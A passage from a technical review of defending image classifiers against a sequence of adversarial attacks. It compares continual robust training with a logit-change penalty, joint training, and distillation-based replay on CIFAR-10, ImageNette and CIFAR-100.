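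A simpler explanation is that the harder condition often contains the easier one. Zhou and Hua also trained on a weak and a strong PGD attack in both orders. When the weak attack came first, final accuracy under it was 36.59%, against 37.03% for joint training on both. When the strong attack came first, final accuracy under it was 10.89%, against 36.57% for joint training. Any change within the weak attack's budget is also within the strong attack's, so training on the strong attack still protects against the weak one, but training on the weak attack doesn't protect against larger changes. (The paper gives the strong budget as 8/255 and the weak one as 80/255, which must be a mistake.) This explains the CIFAR-10 and MNIST results well, but not why CIFAR-100 shows the opposite pattern.

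They also plotted the model's internal features in two dimensions and found that images of one class, such as dogs, formed one cluster when attacked with FGSM and another when attacked with PGD. They argue that learning the new cluster means forgetting the old one, but the plot doesn't show that the separation causes the forgetting. Their remedy brings the clusters together and reduces forgetting, but it also makes the new model imitate the old one's outputs, which could reduce forgetting by itself.

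### How far an update can safely move the weights

In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested a much wider range of attacks. They started from an L∞-trained CIFAR-10 model, fine-tuned it on one attack at a time for three epochs, and compared accuracy under every attack before and after. The changes added up to slightly less than zero, even though training on an attack should at least raise accuracy under that attack. Training on pixel-limited attacks helped against most of the others, such as artificial fog or blur, but training on most of those others reduced accuracy under the pixel-limited attacks.

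They explain the losses with a bound on what one update can do. Let $R_{\text{avg}}$ be the average loss under an old and a new attack, and let the update change the weights by $\Delta\theta$ in the direction that lowers the new attack's loss. Then, approximately,

$$\Delta R_{\text{avg}} \;\lesssim\; -\|\nabla R_{\text{avg}}\| \, \|\Delta\theta\| \cos\psi \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_{\max}\|\Delta\theta\|^2 .$$

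Here $\psi$ is the angle between the gradient of the average loss and the gradient of the new attack's loss. If they point in similar directions, $\cos\psi$ is near one and the update helps on average. The number $\lambda_{\max}$ is the sharpest upward curvature of the average loss. The benefit grows in proportion to the distance moved, but the possible harm from curvature grows with its square, so a long enough update can undo the gain. The average loss is sure to fall, within this approximation, if

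$$\|\Delta\theta\| < \frac{2\,\|\nabla R_{\text{avg}}\| \cos\psi}{\lambda_{\max}} .$$

If the gradient has length 1 and the curvature is 10, the weights can safely move 0.1 when $\cos\psi = 0.5$, but only 0.02 when $\cos\psi = 0.1$.

Wang and colleagues conclude from this that weight drift is the main cause of failure in sequential training. The bound includes drift, disagreement between gradients, and curvature, but it doesn't show which matters most in a real network. It also assumes one small step, while three epochs of fine-tuning involve many steps. Disagreement between gradients doesn't prove a conflict in the sense used here either, because the gradients may disagree at the current weights even when other weights would defend against both attacks.

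Their longer experiment, with 21 attacks, gives better evidence. Over ten epochs, a model that rotated through the attacks in a fixed order reached 51.23% average accuracy on CIFAR-10, up from 33.51%, while a model that trained on all 21 at every step reached 51.46%. Training on one attack at a time is therefore harmless if the model keeps returning to the others, and the damage seems to come from staying with one attack for too long.

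### A dataset on which no model can resist both attacks

Better scheduling can't remove a true conflict. Tramèr and Boneh proved that conflicts exist on a simple artificial dataset with two equally common labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Each example has one strong feature and many weak ones:

$$x_0 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p_0 \\ -y & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad x_1, \dots, x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta, 1), \qquad \eta = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{d}} .$$

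The strong feature equals the label most of the time. Each weak feature is mostly random noise, with an average shifted very slightly towards the label. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\alpha = 3$, for example, each is shifted by only 0.03, but the sum of the weak features averages 300 for positive examples and −300 for negative ones, with a standard deviation of 100. The sign of the sum therefore gives the right label about 99.9% of the time.

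The L∞ attack may change every feature by up to $2\eta$, which is 0.06 here. This moves the sum of the weak features from around 300 to around −300, but the strong feature only from 1 to 0.94. An L1 attack has a limit on the total change across all features, which is 2 here. Changing the strong feature by 2 flips it from 1 to −1, while changing the weak features by a total of 2 only lowers their sum from around 300 to around 298. A classifier that uses only the strong feature therefore withstands the L∞ attack and fails under the L1 attack, and one that uses only the weak features does the opposite.

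A cleverer combination of features can't escape this either. Take a positive example under the L∞ attack. Its strong feature still looks positive, but its weak features look negative. Now take a negative example under the L1 attack. Its weak features still look negative, but its strong feature has been flipped and looks positive. These two kinds of attacked example have exactly the same distribution, so whatever a classifier answers is right for one and wrong for the other. The same holds with the signs reversed. It follows that

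$$\text{accuracy under L∞} + \text{accuracy under L1} \le 1 ,$$

and a model can do no better on average than one that always gives the same answer.

The proof holds only if each attack is strong enough to completely reverse one group of features and no information lies outside the two groups. Tramèr and Boneh describe other attack budgets for the same data at which only a non-linear model can withstand both attacks. So whether two attacks conflict depends on their budgets and the kind of model.

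They prove a similar result for L∞ perturbations combined with small rotations and shifts. A shift can move the strong feature to any of $N$ positions and so hide it among the weak ones. The average error is then at least $1/2 - O(1/\sqrt{N})$, which approaches the error rate of random guessing as $N$ grows.

Photographs probably don't meet the proof's conditions. People can still recognise a dog after either kind of small change, so some information must survive both. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that their dataset is far simpler than real images. They suggest that current networks rely on superficial patterns that behave like the dataset's features, in which case the conflict would come from what networks learn rather than from the images themselves.

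### How large the conflict is on real images

Tramèr and Boneh compared specialists with a joint model that trains on whichever attack gives the higher loss for each image.

| Data and attack | Specialist | Joint model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 71.0% | 65.7% | 5.3 |
| CIFAR-10, L1 | 66.2% | 62.5% | 3.7 |
| MNIST, L∞ | 91.1% | 71.7% | 19.4 |
| MNIST, L1 | 78.5% | 62.6% | 15.9 |
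| MNIST, L2 | 71.8% | 56.0% | 15.8 |

The CIFAR-10 differences are small compared with those on the artificial dataset, where resisting one attack perfectly means failing completely under the other. They are also uncertain, because each accuracy was measured on 1,000 test images and has a margin of error of about three points either way. The MNIST differences are larger, but gradient masking inflates them. During training, the joint model came to hide the gradients that the L1 and L2 attacks relied on, so it never really trained against strong versions of those attacks.

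The joint CIFAR-10 model also classified all of its training images correctly, so it had enough capacity to fit both defences but could not generalise them to new images. This suggests that more data or better training could help, and that the failure is not a hard limit.

Later results are mostly consistent with a real but modest conflict. When Wang and colleagues added more kinds of attack to their training, average accuracy rose steadily while accuracy under the pixel-limited attacks declined slightly. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on weight statistics to an existing joint method, and claims the highest union accuracy yet under L1, L2 and L∞ on CIFAR-10. If a change in training raises union accuracy, at least part of the earlier gap came from the training method rather than the attacks.

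### Why not train against everything in advance?

If joint training lowers accuracy by only a few points, a defender might train against every attack before release. One obstacle is computing time, because the usual joint methods run every attack on every image. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, training on all 21 attacks at each step took 47,241 seconds. Rotating through the attacks took 2,375 seconds and reached nearly the same average accuracy. Computing time is therefore a smaller obstacle than it was in 2019, when Tramèr and Boneh listed it as an open problem.

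The harder obstacle is that nobody has a list of future attacks. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, measured how well existing defences cope with attacks they haven't trained on. They compared each model's accuracy under an attack with that of a small network trained on that attack alone:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{model's accuracy}}{\text{specialist's accuracy}} .$$

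A model scores 50 if its accuracy is 20% where the specialist's is 40%. The highest average score over the benchmark's 180 combinations of attack and strength was 67.76. The highest worst-case score was 3.30. The model that achieved it was trained on changes that are small when measured by another network's internal features, which roughly reflect what people notice.

Dai and colleagues later described this result in their position paper as 3.3% robustness, which is easy to mistake for accuracy. The score is a percentage of the specialist's accuracy, so the classifier's own accuracy is lower than 3.3% unless the specialist was perfect. If the specialist's accuracy were 40%, a score of 3.30 would mean 1.3% accuracy, compared with 10% for random guessing among ten classes.

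The low score mainly shows that protection doesn't carry over to unfamiliar attacks. It is sometimes read as proof that one model can't resist many attacks, but none of the 16 models had trained on the full set, and the one with the best worst-case score had trained on only 11.6% of it. Some tests also went far beyond the training budgets, with L2 changes up to five times as large. Attacks that move pixels were the hardest. The best score under elastic distortion, averaged over its strengths, was 38.48.

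Some of the usual improvements raised only the average score. Adding a million synthetic training images raised the average for one kind of model but left its worst-case score about the same. Longer training raised the average but lowered the worst-case score, because accuracy under elastic attacks fell. Larger networks often scored below smaller ones, apparently because they fitted the training attacks too closely.

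The 3.30 figure dates from 2023, and no later result directly replaces it. Wang and colleagues report about 52% average accuracy for their best methods on 21 attacks, but they trained on all 21 and adjusted most of the attack strengths so that the starting model kept between 20% and 60% accuracy. Their main results also give averages rather than union accuracy. They show that training on many known attacks is feasible, but not how well the resulting model would resist an attack it wasn't trained on.

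## Fine-tuning on each new attack with a penalty on logit change

If forgetting causes most of the damage from an update, a defender can start from the old weights and limit how much the update changes them. Dai and colleagues build continual robust training (CRT) on this idea, combining short rounds of fine-tuning with a penalty on how far an attack can move the logits.

### From initial training to the next update

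CRT begins before release with ordinary adversarial training on whatever attack the defender knows. In the CIFAR-10 experiments this means 100 epochs with ten-step PGD and a step size of 0.1, which falls tenfold at the halfway point and again at three quarters. Once a new attack becomes known, the defender does the following:

1. Implement the attack so that it can run on the labelled training images, and add it to the list of known attacks.
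2. Fine-tune the released weights for 10 epochs, with a step size of 0.001, on images attacked afresh in every batch.
3. Test the model under the known attacks after each epoch and keep the weights from the best one.
4. Release those weights, and start from them when the next attack appears.

The fine-tuning step size is a hundredth of the original, so the weights stay fairly close to their old values. This isn't enough to prevent forgetting, since the 24-point loss under L2 attacks after training on StAdv happened at this step size.

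### Choosing which attack to train on

By the third update, the defender knows four attacks and must choose which to run on each training image. Dai and colleagues compare three rules for making this choice.

Newest-only fine-tuning applies the new attack to every image. It doesn't replay earlier attacks, so it is mainly useful for showing how much the model forgets. Worst-case fine-tuning runs every known attack on every image and trains on the one that gives the highest loss. This closely follows the definition of union accuracy, but updates take longer as the number of known attacks grows. On CIFAR-10, an update took 4.00 hours with two known attacks, 5.62 with three and 8.45 with four.

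Croce and Hein proposed a cheaper rule in 2022 for attacks with limits such as L1 and L∞, and Dai and colleagues extend it to arbitrary attacks. It picks one attack per batch. The training program keeps a running average $e_a$ of the model's error under each attack $a$, and picks attack $a$ with probability

$$p_a = \frac{e_a}{\sum_b e_b} .$$

One CIFAR-10 model trained this way had final test errors of roughly 31% for L2, 55% for StAdv, 64% for L∞ and 32% for ReColor. If the running errors had these values, the rule would assign about 17% of batches to L2, 30% to StAdv, 35% to L∞ and 18% to ReColor. If the model starts to forget StAdv, its error under StAdv rises and the rule selects that attack more often. Each update takes about 2.3 hours, regardless of how many attacks are on the list.

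Error-based sampling does not distinguish between an attack the model has forgotten and one that is simply hard to resist, since both produce a high error. More batches will help if the model has forgotten the attack, but if the attack is hard, they may achieve little and take training time from the others. The method also measures error on each attack separately, while union accuracy counts an image only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack.

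### A bound on the gap between two attacks

The penalty comes from a theorem about a single model under two attacks. Let $h(x)$ be the model's logits for image $x$, and let $C_i(x)$ be the set of images that attack $i$ may produce from $x$. The average distance that attack $i$ can move the logits, over $n$ sampled images, is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_{x' \in C_i(x_j)} \| h(x') - h(x_j) \|_2 .$$

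The theorem makes two assumptions about the loss. When the logits move by a distance $d$, the loss changes by at most $M_1 d$ (mathematicians call such a loss Lipschitz), and it always lies between 0 and $M_2$. If $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the expected losses under the two attacks and $L_1$ is the larger, then with probability at least $1 - \rho$

$$L_1 - L_2 \;\le\; M_1 (r_1 + r_2) + M_2 \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\rho)}{2n}} .$$

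The proof compares the two altered copies that the attacks make of one image. The difference in loss between the copies is at most $M_1$ times the distance between their logits. By the triangle inequality, that distance is at most the sum of the copies' distances from the clean image's logits, and each of those is at most the largest distance the attack can achieve. Averaging over the images gives the first term. The second term covers the chance that the sample is unrepresentative, and comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded quantities is likely to stray from its expected value.

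For 10,000 images, 95% confidence and a loss of at most 1, the sampling term as printed is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{20{,}000}} \approx 0.014 .$$

The figure should strictly be about 0.027. Hoeffding's inequality depends on the width of each quantity's range, and the difference between the losses under the two attacks can range from $-M_2$ to $M_2$, which is twice the width that the proof uses. The error makes little practical difference.

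A corollary applies the same limit to the gap between the union loss (the loss when the attacker picks the worse attack for each image) and the loss on clean images. The printed sampling term is correct for this gap if the attacks can also leave an image unchanged, because the union loss then can't be lower than the clean loss.

### Testing the assumptions

The two most important losses in this field each break one of the assumptions. Cross-entropy satisfies the Lipschitz condition with $M_1 = \sqrt{2}$, but it has no upper limit, since it keeps growing as the classifier becomes more confident in a wrong answer. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, is bounded, but that loss isn't Lipschitz. If the correct class has a logit of 2.01 and the runner-up has 2.00, raising the lower logit by 0.02 takes the loss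 from 0 to 1. The closer the two logits are, the smaller the change needed to cause the same jump, so no finite $M_1$ satisfies the condition.

For a fixed network and pixel values between 0 and 1, cross-entropy has a maximum because the logits are bounded. This makes the theorem formally valid, though perhaps not useful. If the loss could reach 30 on some image, the printed sampling term would grow from 0.014 to 0.41.

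Other losses meet both conditions, such as cross-entropy cut off at a fixed ceiling and $1 - p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The second never exceeds 1, and calculus gives $M_1 = \sqrt{2}/4 \approx 0.35$. A misclassified image has $p_y \le 0.5$, so the error rate is at most twice the average of this loss. Suppose one attack can move the logits by 0.5 on average and another by 0.7. The gap in this loss is then at most $0.35 \times 1.2 + 0.027$, or about 0.45, which is a loose limit for a loss that only runs from 0 to 1.

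The theorem limits the difference between the losses under two attacks, not their size, so a model can close the gap by getting worse under the easier attack. For example, the logits of a classifier that ignores its input never change, so both distances are zero and its loss is the same under every attack, but its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10% under all of them. A penalty based on the theorem therefore only makes sense alongside a loss that rewards correct answers.

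Three further gaps separate the theorem from the use that Dai and colleagues make of it:

- It compares one model under two attacks. Forgetting is a difference between two models, before and after an update, and Dai and colleagues list this extension as future work.
- The limit includes the distance for the unknown attack, which the defender can't measure or penalise in advance. Penalising the known attack helps only if it also makes the logits steadier under the other.
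- The sampling term assumes images that had no part in training the model, while the penalty uses the training images.

The theorem therefore motivates the penalty more than it justifies it. In one experiment, Dai and colleagues directly tested whether the gap between union loss and clean loss tracks the total logit distance. They fine-tuned an L2-trained model for 25 epochs to withstand StAdv as well, once without a penalty, once with a noise-based penalty and once with the attack-based one. In each run, the gap rose and fell with the logit distance, and both were clearly smaller with either penalty. Both also grew during training in all three runs. Without a penalty, the gap grew because the union loss rose while the clean loss fell. With either penalty, it grew because the clean loss fell faster than the union loss. This is a much better outcome, but the theorem doesn't predict it.

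### The penalty and its cheaper versions

Adversarial L2 regularisation (ALR) takes the average logit distance from the theorem, here written $r$, and adds it to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda r .$$

Here $L$ is the adversarial training loss, and $\lambda$, usually 0.5, sets the strength of the penalty. The distance $r$ is computed for the attack that the model is training on and averaged over the training images. The "L2" in the name refers to the distance between logits. The penalty works with any attack, including StAdv and ReColor.

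For example, suppose an image has clean logits of 5, 1 and 0, where the first class is correct, and an attack changes them to 3, 2 and 0. The prediction is still right and the cross-entropy is only 0.35. But the logits have moved by $\sqrt{2^2 + 1^2} \approx 2.24$, so the penalty adds 1.12 at $\lambda = 0.5$. Adversarial training alone would have little loss left to reduce on this image, while the penalty keeps pushing the model to respond less to the attack.

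Computing the penalty requires a separate search for the input change that moves the logits furthest, rather than the one that raises the loss most. Dai and colleagues limit the computation by taking a single step in this search. When error-based sampling has picked an attack for a batch, the penalty uses the same attack.

ALR resembles TRADES, an earlier defence that penalises the difference between the model's outputs on clean and attacked images, but measures it on probabilities rather than logits. ALR is also similar to variation regularisation, which uses the largest distance between the outputs for two attacked copies of an image. By the triangle inequality, as in the proof, this distance is between one and two times ALR's.

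The noise-based versions skip the search and add random noise to the image, then penalise the resulting change in the logits. Dai and colleagues use Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 and uniform noise between −2 and 2. Uniform noise of that size would obscure an image whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the code probably uses a different scale for the noise.

### Four attacks in sequence

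The main test trains a CIFAR-10 model against L2, StAdv, L∞ and ReColor attacks, in that order. The table gives union accuracy (%) over the attacks known at each stage. The models fine-tuned with the penalty also had it in initial training, at $\lambda = 1$.

| Update rule | After StAdv | After L∞ | After ReColor | Final clean accuracy | Hours, three updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest only | 41.05 | 7.95 | 2.49 | 90.41 | 7.46 |
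| Newest only, with ALR | 55.04 | 36.66 | 19.20 | 90.45 | 10.74 |
| Sampled by error | 48.13 | 28.96 | 29.44 | 86.64 | 7.01 |
| Sampled by error, with ALR | 55.83 | 35.68 | 34.92 | 87.62 | 9.69 |
| Worst case | 51.32 | 35.18 | 36.02 | 83.64 | 18.07 |

The penalty reduces forgetting in this sequence. The update on StAdv alone lowered accuracy under L2 by 24 points without the penalty and by less than 8 with it, from 69.84% to 62.22%. Accuracy under StAdv was also higher with the penalty, 61.5% against 54.5%, so the model didn't retain its defence against L2 by learning less about StAdv.

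ALR can't replace replay, however. After two updates, training with ALR on only the newest attack had the highest union accuracy in the table, but the ReColor update then cut that accuracy from 36.66% to 19.20%.

In return, training on ReColor raised accuracy under that attack only from 68.62% to 69.26%. With error-based sampling and ALR, it rose from 72.16% to 72.35%, while union accuracy over all four attacks fell from 35.52% to 34.92%. In both cases the defender would have done better not to update the model. CRT as described always fine-tunes when an attack becomes known, but testing the deployed model under the new attack first takes little time and could avoid a harmful update.

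The penalty raised the final union accuracy of error-based sampling by 5.48 points. Almost all of the improvement came from StAdv, where accuracy rose from 44.81% to 58.5%. Accuracy under L2 and L∞ changed by less than a point. Extra computing time doesn't explain the result, because sampling without the penalty reached only 31.21% even when each update ran for 25 epochs. The last of those updates took 5.90 hours, compared with 3.35 hours for the last update with the penalty.

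Worst-case fine-tuning still performed slightly better than sampling with ALR. Including initial training, the two took about the same total time, 26.75 hours for worst-case fine-tuning and 26.86 for sampling with ALR, because the penalty roughly doubled the initial training time. Sampling with ALR is faster for each update, which matters more when attackers are already using the new attack. Dai and colleagues don't report results for worst-case fine-tuning with the penalty, which is the obvious combination to try.

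The penalty can also be applied one layer earlier, to the features from which the network computes its logits. At the stronger of two settings, this raised the final union to 37.15%, but clean accuracy fell to 83.94%. The last update took 2.91 hours. Worst-case fine-tuning had a lower union and similar clean accuracy, and took about three times as long.

### How much the initial model contributes

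Much of the benefit was present before any fine-tuning. Both initial models were trained only on L2 attacks, but they performed very differently under the other three attacks.

| Initial model | Clean | L2 | StAdv | L∞ | ReColor | Union of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 91.17 | 69.70 | 2.08 | 28.41 | 44.94 | 1.24 |
| With ALR | 89.43 | 69.84 | 48.23 | 34.00 | 65.46 | 31.27 |

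Three updates with sampling and ALR raised union accuracy over all four attacks from 31.27% to 34.92%, but it dropped along the way. After the StAdv update, it was 15.29%, and accuracy under L∞ was 15.36%, less than half of what it had been at release. The defender didn't yet know about L∞, so the update looked successful when measured by union accuracy over the known attacks, but an attacker who already knew L∞ would have found the updated model easier to fool than the original.

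The rise in accuracy under StAdv from 2% to 48% is surprisingly large for an attack the model never trained on. Dai and colleagues measured L2 and L∞ accuracy with AutoAttack, which is hard to defeat by masking gradients, but they measured StAdv and ReColor accuracy with a 20-step gradient-based search. The penalty on logit change could also flatten the gradients that this search relies on. Such gradient masking inflated some of Tramèr and Boneh's MNIST results. Nothing in the results shows that it happened here, but a StAdv search that doesn't use gradients would settle whether it did.

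Small differences under untrained attacks also deserve caution. Elsewhere in the same work, an L2-trained model without a penalty had 33.69% accuracy under ReColor, 11 points lower than the one in the table, although the two had almost equal clean accuracy.

### Fine-tuning or retraining from scratch

Joint training from scratch on all four attacks, with the worst attack chosen for each image, reached 37.44% union accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 61 hours. CRT with sampling and ALR reached 34.92% in 27 hours, including initial training. Its average accuracy was 58.85%, compared with 54.5% for the best model trained from scratch. An appendix to the paper gives shorter times for some of these runs, but joint training still takes more than twice as long as CRT.

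In their conference talk, Dai and colleagues said CRT made each update more than three times as fast. The comparison seems to be with the fastest kind of joint training, which picks one attack at random for each batch and takes 11 to 13 hours. That method reached 30.76% union accuracy, so CRT was both faster and more accurate by this measure. CRT's last update was about 18 times as fast as worst-case joint training.

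Results on the other datasets are less favourable. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photographs like those in CIFAR-10. The table shows final union accuracy over the same four attacks. When L∞ came first, the later attacks were StAdv, ReColor and L2, in that order.

| Dataset, initial attack | Joint, from scratch | Worst-case fine-tuning | Sampled | Sampled, with ALR |
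|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 37.44 | 36.02 | 29.44 | 34.92 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 37.44 | 41.48 | 37.23 | 38.24 |
| ImageNette, L2 | 55.31 | 41.40 | 36.31 | 42.62 |
| ImageNette, L∞ | 55.31 | 54.19 | 50.55 | 51.95 |
| CIFAR-100, L2 | 18.74 | 14.55 | 10.57 | 8.11 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ | 19.15 | 18.61 | 15.83 | 15.96 |

Joint training does best in every row except the second. Worst-case fine-tuning beats sampling with ALR in five of the six rows, so the penalty is best seen as a way to make sampling, which takes less compute, more competitive. The penalty improves sampling in five rows, but the gain is 5 to 6 points when training on CIFAR-10 or ImageNette starts with L2 and at most 1.4 points when training starts with L∞.

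The choice of initial attack matters more than the penalty. On ImageNette, starting with L∞ instead of L2 raises accuracy by 9 to 14 points for each kind of fine-tuning. The penalised L∞ model already had 52.92% union accuracy over all four attacks at release, slightly more than after its three updates. A defender who knows both attacks at the start should probably begin with L∞, or with both. Dai and colleagues leave open how to choose the initial attack in general.

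CIFAR-100 provides the clearest evidence against the penalty. When a model trained on L∞ was fine-tuned on StAdv alone, accuracy under L∞ ended at 15.43% without ALR and 3.81% with it. On CIFAR-10, ALR had the opposite effect. Dai and colleagues suggest that robustness to several attacks is hard to achieve at all on CIFAR-100, because even the best accuracies under StAdv and L∞ are low. The strength of the penalty may also be part of the problem. If each logit moves by the same amount, the distance across 100 logits is about three times the distance across 10, so $\lambda = 0.5$ may be a much stronger setting on CIFAR-100. Results for several values of $\lambda$ on this dataset would help decide between the two explanations.

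Another possibility is that the network is too small. Models need more capacity to resist attacks, and may need still more for each new attack. Dai and colleagues suggest but haven't tested adding parameters during fine-tuning, for instance through adapters, which are small modules inserted between existing layers.

### Separating the penalty's two roles

In the four-attack sequence, the penalised models were trained with ALR during both initial training and fine-tuning. Separate experiments on ImageNette test ALR in each stage alone, on all 144 pairings of 12 initial and 12 new attacks. The 12 attacks are the four above and eight from ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of attacks that search for harmful versions of changes such as snow or JPEG compression. When the initial and new attacks are the same, the new one has a larger budget. All the updates use error-based sampling.

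Using ALR only in fine-tuning raised union accuracy over the two attacks for most pairs. The gain was 8.66 points for StAdv followed by Kaleidoscope, one of the ImageNet-UA attacks, and 7.85 points for L2 followed by Snow. Clean accuracy generally fell.

The gains were mostly in accuracy under the new attack. Accuracy under the initial attack rose for some pairs and fell for others, with no clear pattern except that it generally fell when the new attack was L∞. So in the broadest test available, adding the penalty to fine-tuning helped the model learn the new defence more reliably than it helped preserve the old one, which weakens the claim that ALR reduces forgetting. The large reduction in forgetting on CIFAR-10 may be due more to the penalised initial model, which already resisted StAdv fairly well and needed less change, than to the penalty during fine-tuning.

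Using ALR only in initial training improved every measure except clean accuracy for most pairs, including accuracy under both the initial and the new attack. Clean accuracy stayed about the same in most cases. The gains probably arise because the model is already more accurate under the new attack before fine-tuning, so it needs less change during fine-tuning.

The noise penalties help in initial training but hurt in fine-tuning, where they lowered union accuracy for many pairs, along with accuracy under both the old and the new attack. Training for stability under random noise seems to add a little protection against many attacks while reducing protection against those the model is training on. This tradeoff can be worthwhile before release, when the defender doesn't know which attacks will come, but during an update the attacks in training matter most.

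### Twelve attacks, one of them known

The last experiment measures protection before any update. Dai and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models on a single attack and tested them under all twelve.

| Trained on | Penalty | Clean | Trained attack | Average of 12 | Union of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | None | 91.08 | 70.02 | 44.25 | 0.10 |
| L2 | ALR | 89.57 | 70.29 | 48.92 | 5.94 |
| L2 | Uniform noise | 88.34 | 66.66 | 49.16 | 6.23 |
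| L2 | Gaussian noise | 86.89 | 68.19 | 49.33 | 4.18 |
| L∞ | None | 85.53 | 50.98 | 48.66 | 1.31 |
| L∞ | ALR | 83.18 | 51.47 | 50.02 | 5.52 |
| L∞ | Uniform noise | 78.04 | 40.59 | 51.63 | 8.36 |
| L∞ | Gaussian noise | 80.65 | 46.12 | 52.06 | 6.28 |

Every penalty raises both average and union accuracy. ALR does so without weakening the defence against the attack used in training, while uniform noise lowers the L∞ model's accuracy against that attack by 10 points. The improvement is uneven across attacks. For the L2 model with ALR, StAdv and ReColor account for about 60% of the rise in average accuracy, and accuracy under Kaleidoscope falls slightly.

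The highest union accuracy is 8.36%. A classifier that gave every image the same label would score 10%, so an attacker who could choose freely among the twelve attacks could push all these models below that level. Union accuracy was a little higher on ImageNette, at 13.2% for an L∞ model without a penalty and 17.66% with Gaussian noise, but that dataset is easier on most of these attacks.

More noise gives more of this broad protection but further lowers accuracy on clean images and under the attack used in training. With a stronger penalty of $\lambda = 5$, raising the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise from 0.05 to 0.2 increased an L2-trained CIFAR-10 model's union accuracy over L2, StAdv, L∞ and ReColor from 6.64% to 18.7%. Clean accuracy fell by 3 points and accuracy under L2 by almost 5.

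A defender therefore still has to update when a serious new attack appears, and the choice between fine-tuning and retraining depends on how the new attack relates to the old ones. Dai and colleagues would like a measure of similarity between attacks to guide this choice. As a crude substitute, the defender can immediately measure the deployed model's accuracy under the new attack. If that accuracy is already high, the update may do more harm than good. If it is close to zero, the defender can release a fine-tuned model within hours while training a replacement from scratch. On ImageNette and CIFAR-100, the replacement would probably be the better model.

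## Replay, distillation and learning a new attack from a few examples

Continual robust training needs code for every known attack and labelled training images to run it on, and some defenders have neither. A company that licensed a robust model may have only the weights, not the attacks or images used to train it. A security team that intercepts an unpublished attack may have a hundred altered images but no code for the attack.

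Dai and colleagues think old attacks are usually still available, since a defender who knows them can always run them again. Zhou and Hua assume instead that privacy rules or laws may block access to old attack data, and that joint training takes more computation with each new attack. Their experiments weaken the privacy argument, because every attack in a sequence alters the same training images, so a defender allowed to use those images for a new attack can also use them for the old ones. Sampling one attack per batch also keeps the computation needed for replay roughly constant. Zhou and Hua's method makes most sense when a defender inherits a model from someone else.

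### Altered copies of the new attack

Anisotropic and Isotropic Replay (AIR), the method Zhou and Hua propose, keeps only the previous model from earlier stages. It relies on distillation, in which one model learns to match another model's outputs. Here the previous model, with its weights frozen, is the teacher. AIR has no old attack images on which to compare the two models, so it makes substitutes from the new ones. This is called pseudo-replay. For each batch $X_t$ of images altered by the new attack, AIR does the following:

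1. It computes the usual adversarial training loss $L_{AT}$ from the attacked images and their correct labels.
2. It adds Gaussian noise $r$ to the attacked images, then randomly rotates, crops, flips and partly erases them: $X^{IR} = \mathcal{T}(X_t + \lambda r)$. This should break up the attack's pattern but leave the object recognisable.
3. It blends each attacked image with another from the batch, $X^{AR} = \alpha X_t + (1-\alpha) X_t^{\text{shuffled}}$, with $\alpha$ drawn between 0.3 and 0.7.
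4. It runs the old and new models on both sets of altered images and penalises any difference between their outputs.

The noisy copies are the "isotropic" part, and the blends, which move an image towards another class, are the "anisotropic" part. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k} .$$

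If the old model gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the new one gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.10. The divergence is zero when the outputs match. This term doesn't use the correct labels, so the new model also learns the old one's mistakes.

For blended images, Zhou and Hua first mixed the teacher's outputs for the two original images in the same proportions as the images. Training sometimes collapsed, which they attribute to accumulating errors in the teacher's outputs. They now give the teacher the blended image and use its output instead.

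A regulariser connects the two kinds of training. It asks the new model to give similar outputs for an attacked image $x_t$ and its noisy copy $x_t'$:

$$L_{\text{reg}} = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{j=1}^{2} \mathrm{KL}\left( f^{j}(x_t) \,\|\, f^{j}(x_t') \right) .$$

The two versions $f^1$ and $f^2$ are the same network with different random units switched off, a technique called dropout. The regulariser ties the attacked image to its noisy copy, and distillation ties the new model to the old one on that copy, so the old model indirectly influences how the new one responds to the attack. The full loss is

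$$L_{AIR} = L_{AT} + \lambda_{SD}(L_{IR} + L_{AR}) + \lambda_{\text{reg}} L_{\text{reg}} ,$$

where $L_{IR}$ and $L_{AR}$ are the distillation losses on the noisy and blended images.

### How much AIR retains

Zhou and Hua tested AIR on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using the same sequences of clean images, FGSM and PGD that led to so much forgetting under plain fine-tuning. Each cell below gives the final CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) on the earlier condition, then the later one.

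| Sequence | Plain fine-tuning | AIR | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, then PGD | 71.09 / 45.52 | 75.53 / 45.14 | 72.58 / 44.86 |
| PGD, then clean | 15.19 / 83.59 | 41.21 / 77.02 | 44.86 / 72.58 |
| FGSM, then PGD | 34.90 / 35.21 | 53.39 / 44.12 | 49.81 / 42.56 |
| PGD, then FGSM | 17.14 / 60.24 | 43.00 / 52.26 | 42.56 / 49.81 |

AIR prevents most of the forgetting here and sometimes beats joint training. It helps less on CIFAR-100. For PGD followed by FGSM, it raises final accuracy under PGD from 20.89% to 23.40% but lowers accuracy under FGSM from 30.47% to 27.51%. When a strong PGD attack comes before a weak one on CIFAR-10, AIR's final accuracy under the strong attack is 29.09%, well above plain fine-tuning but below joint training.

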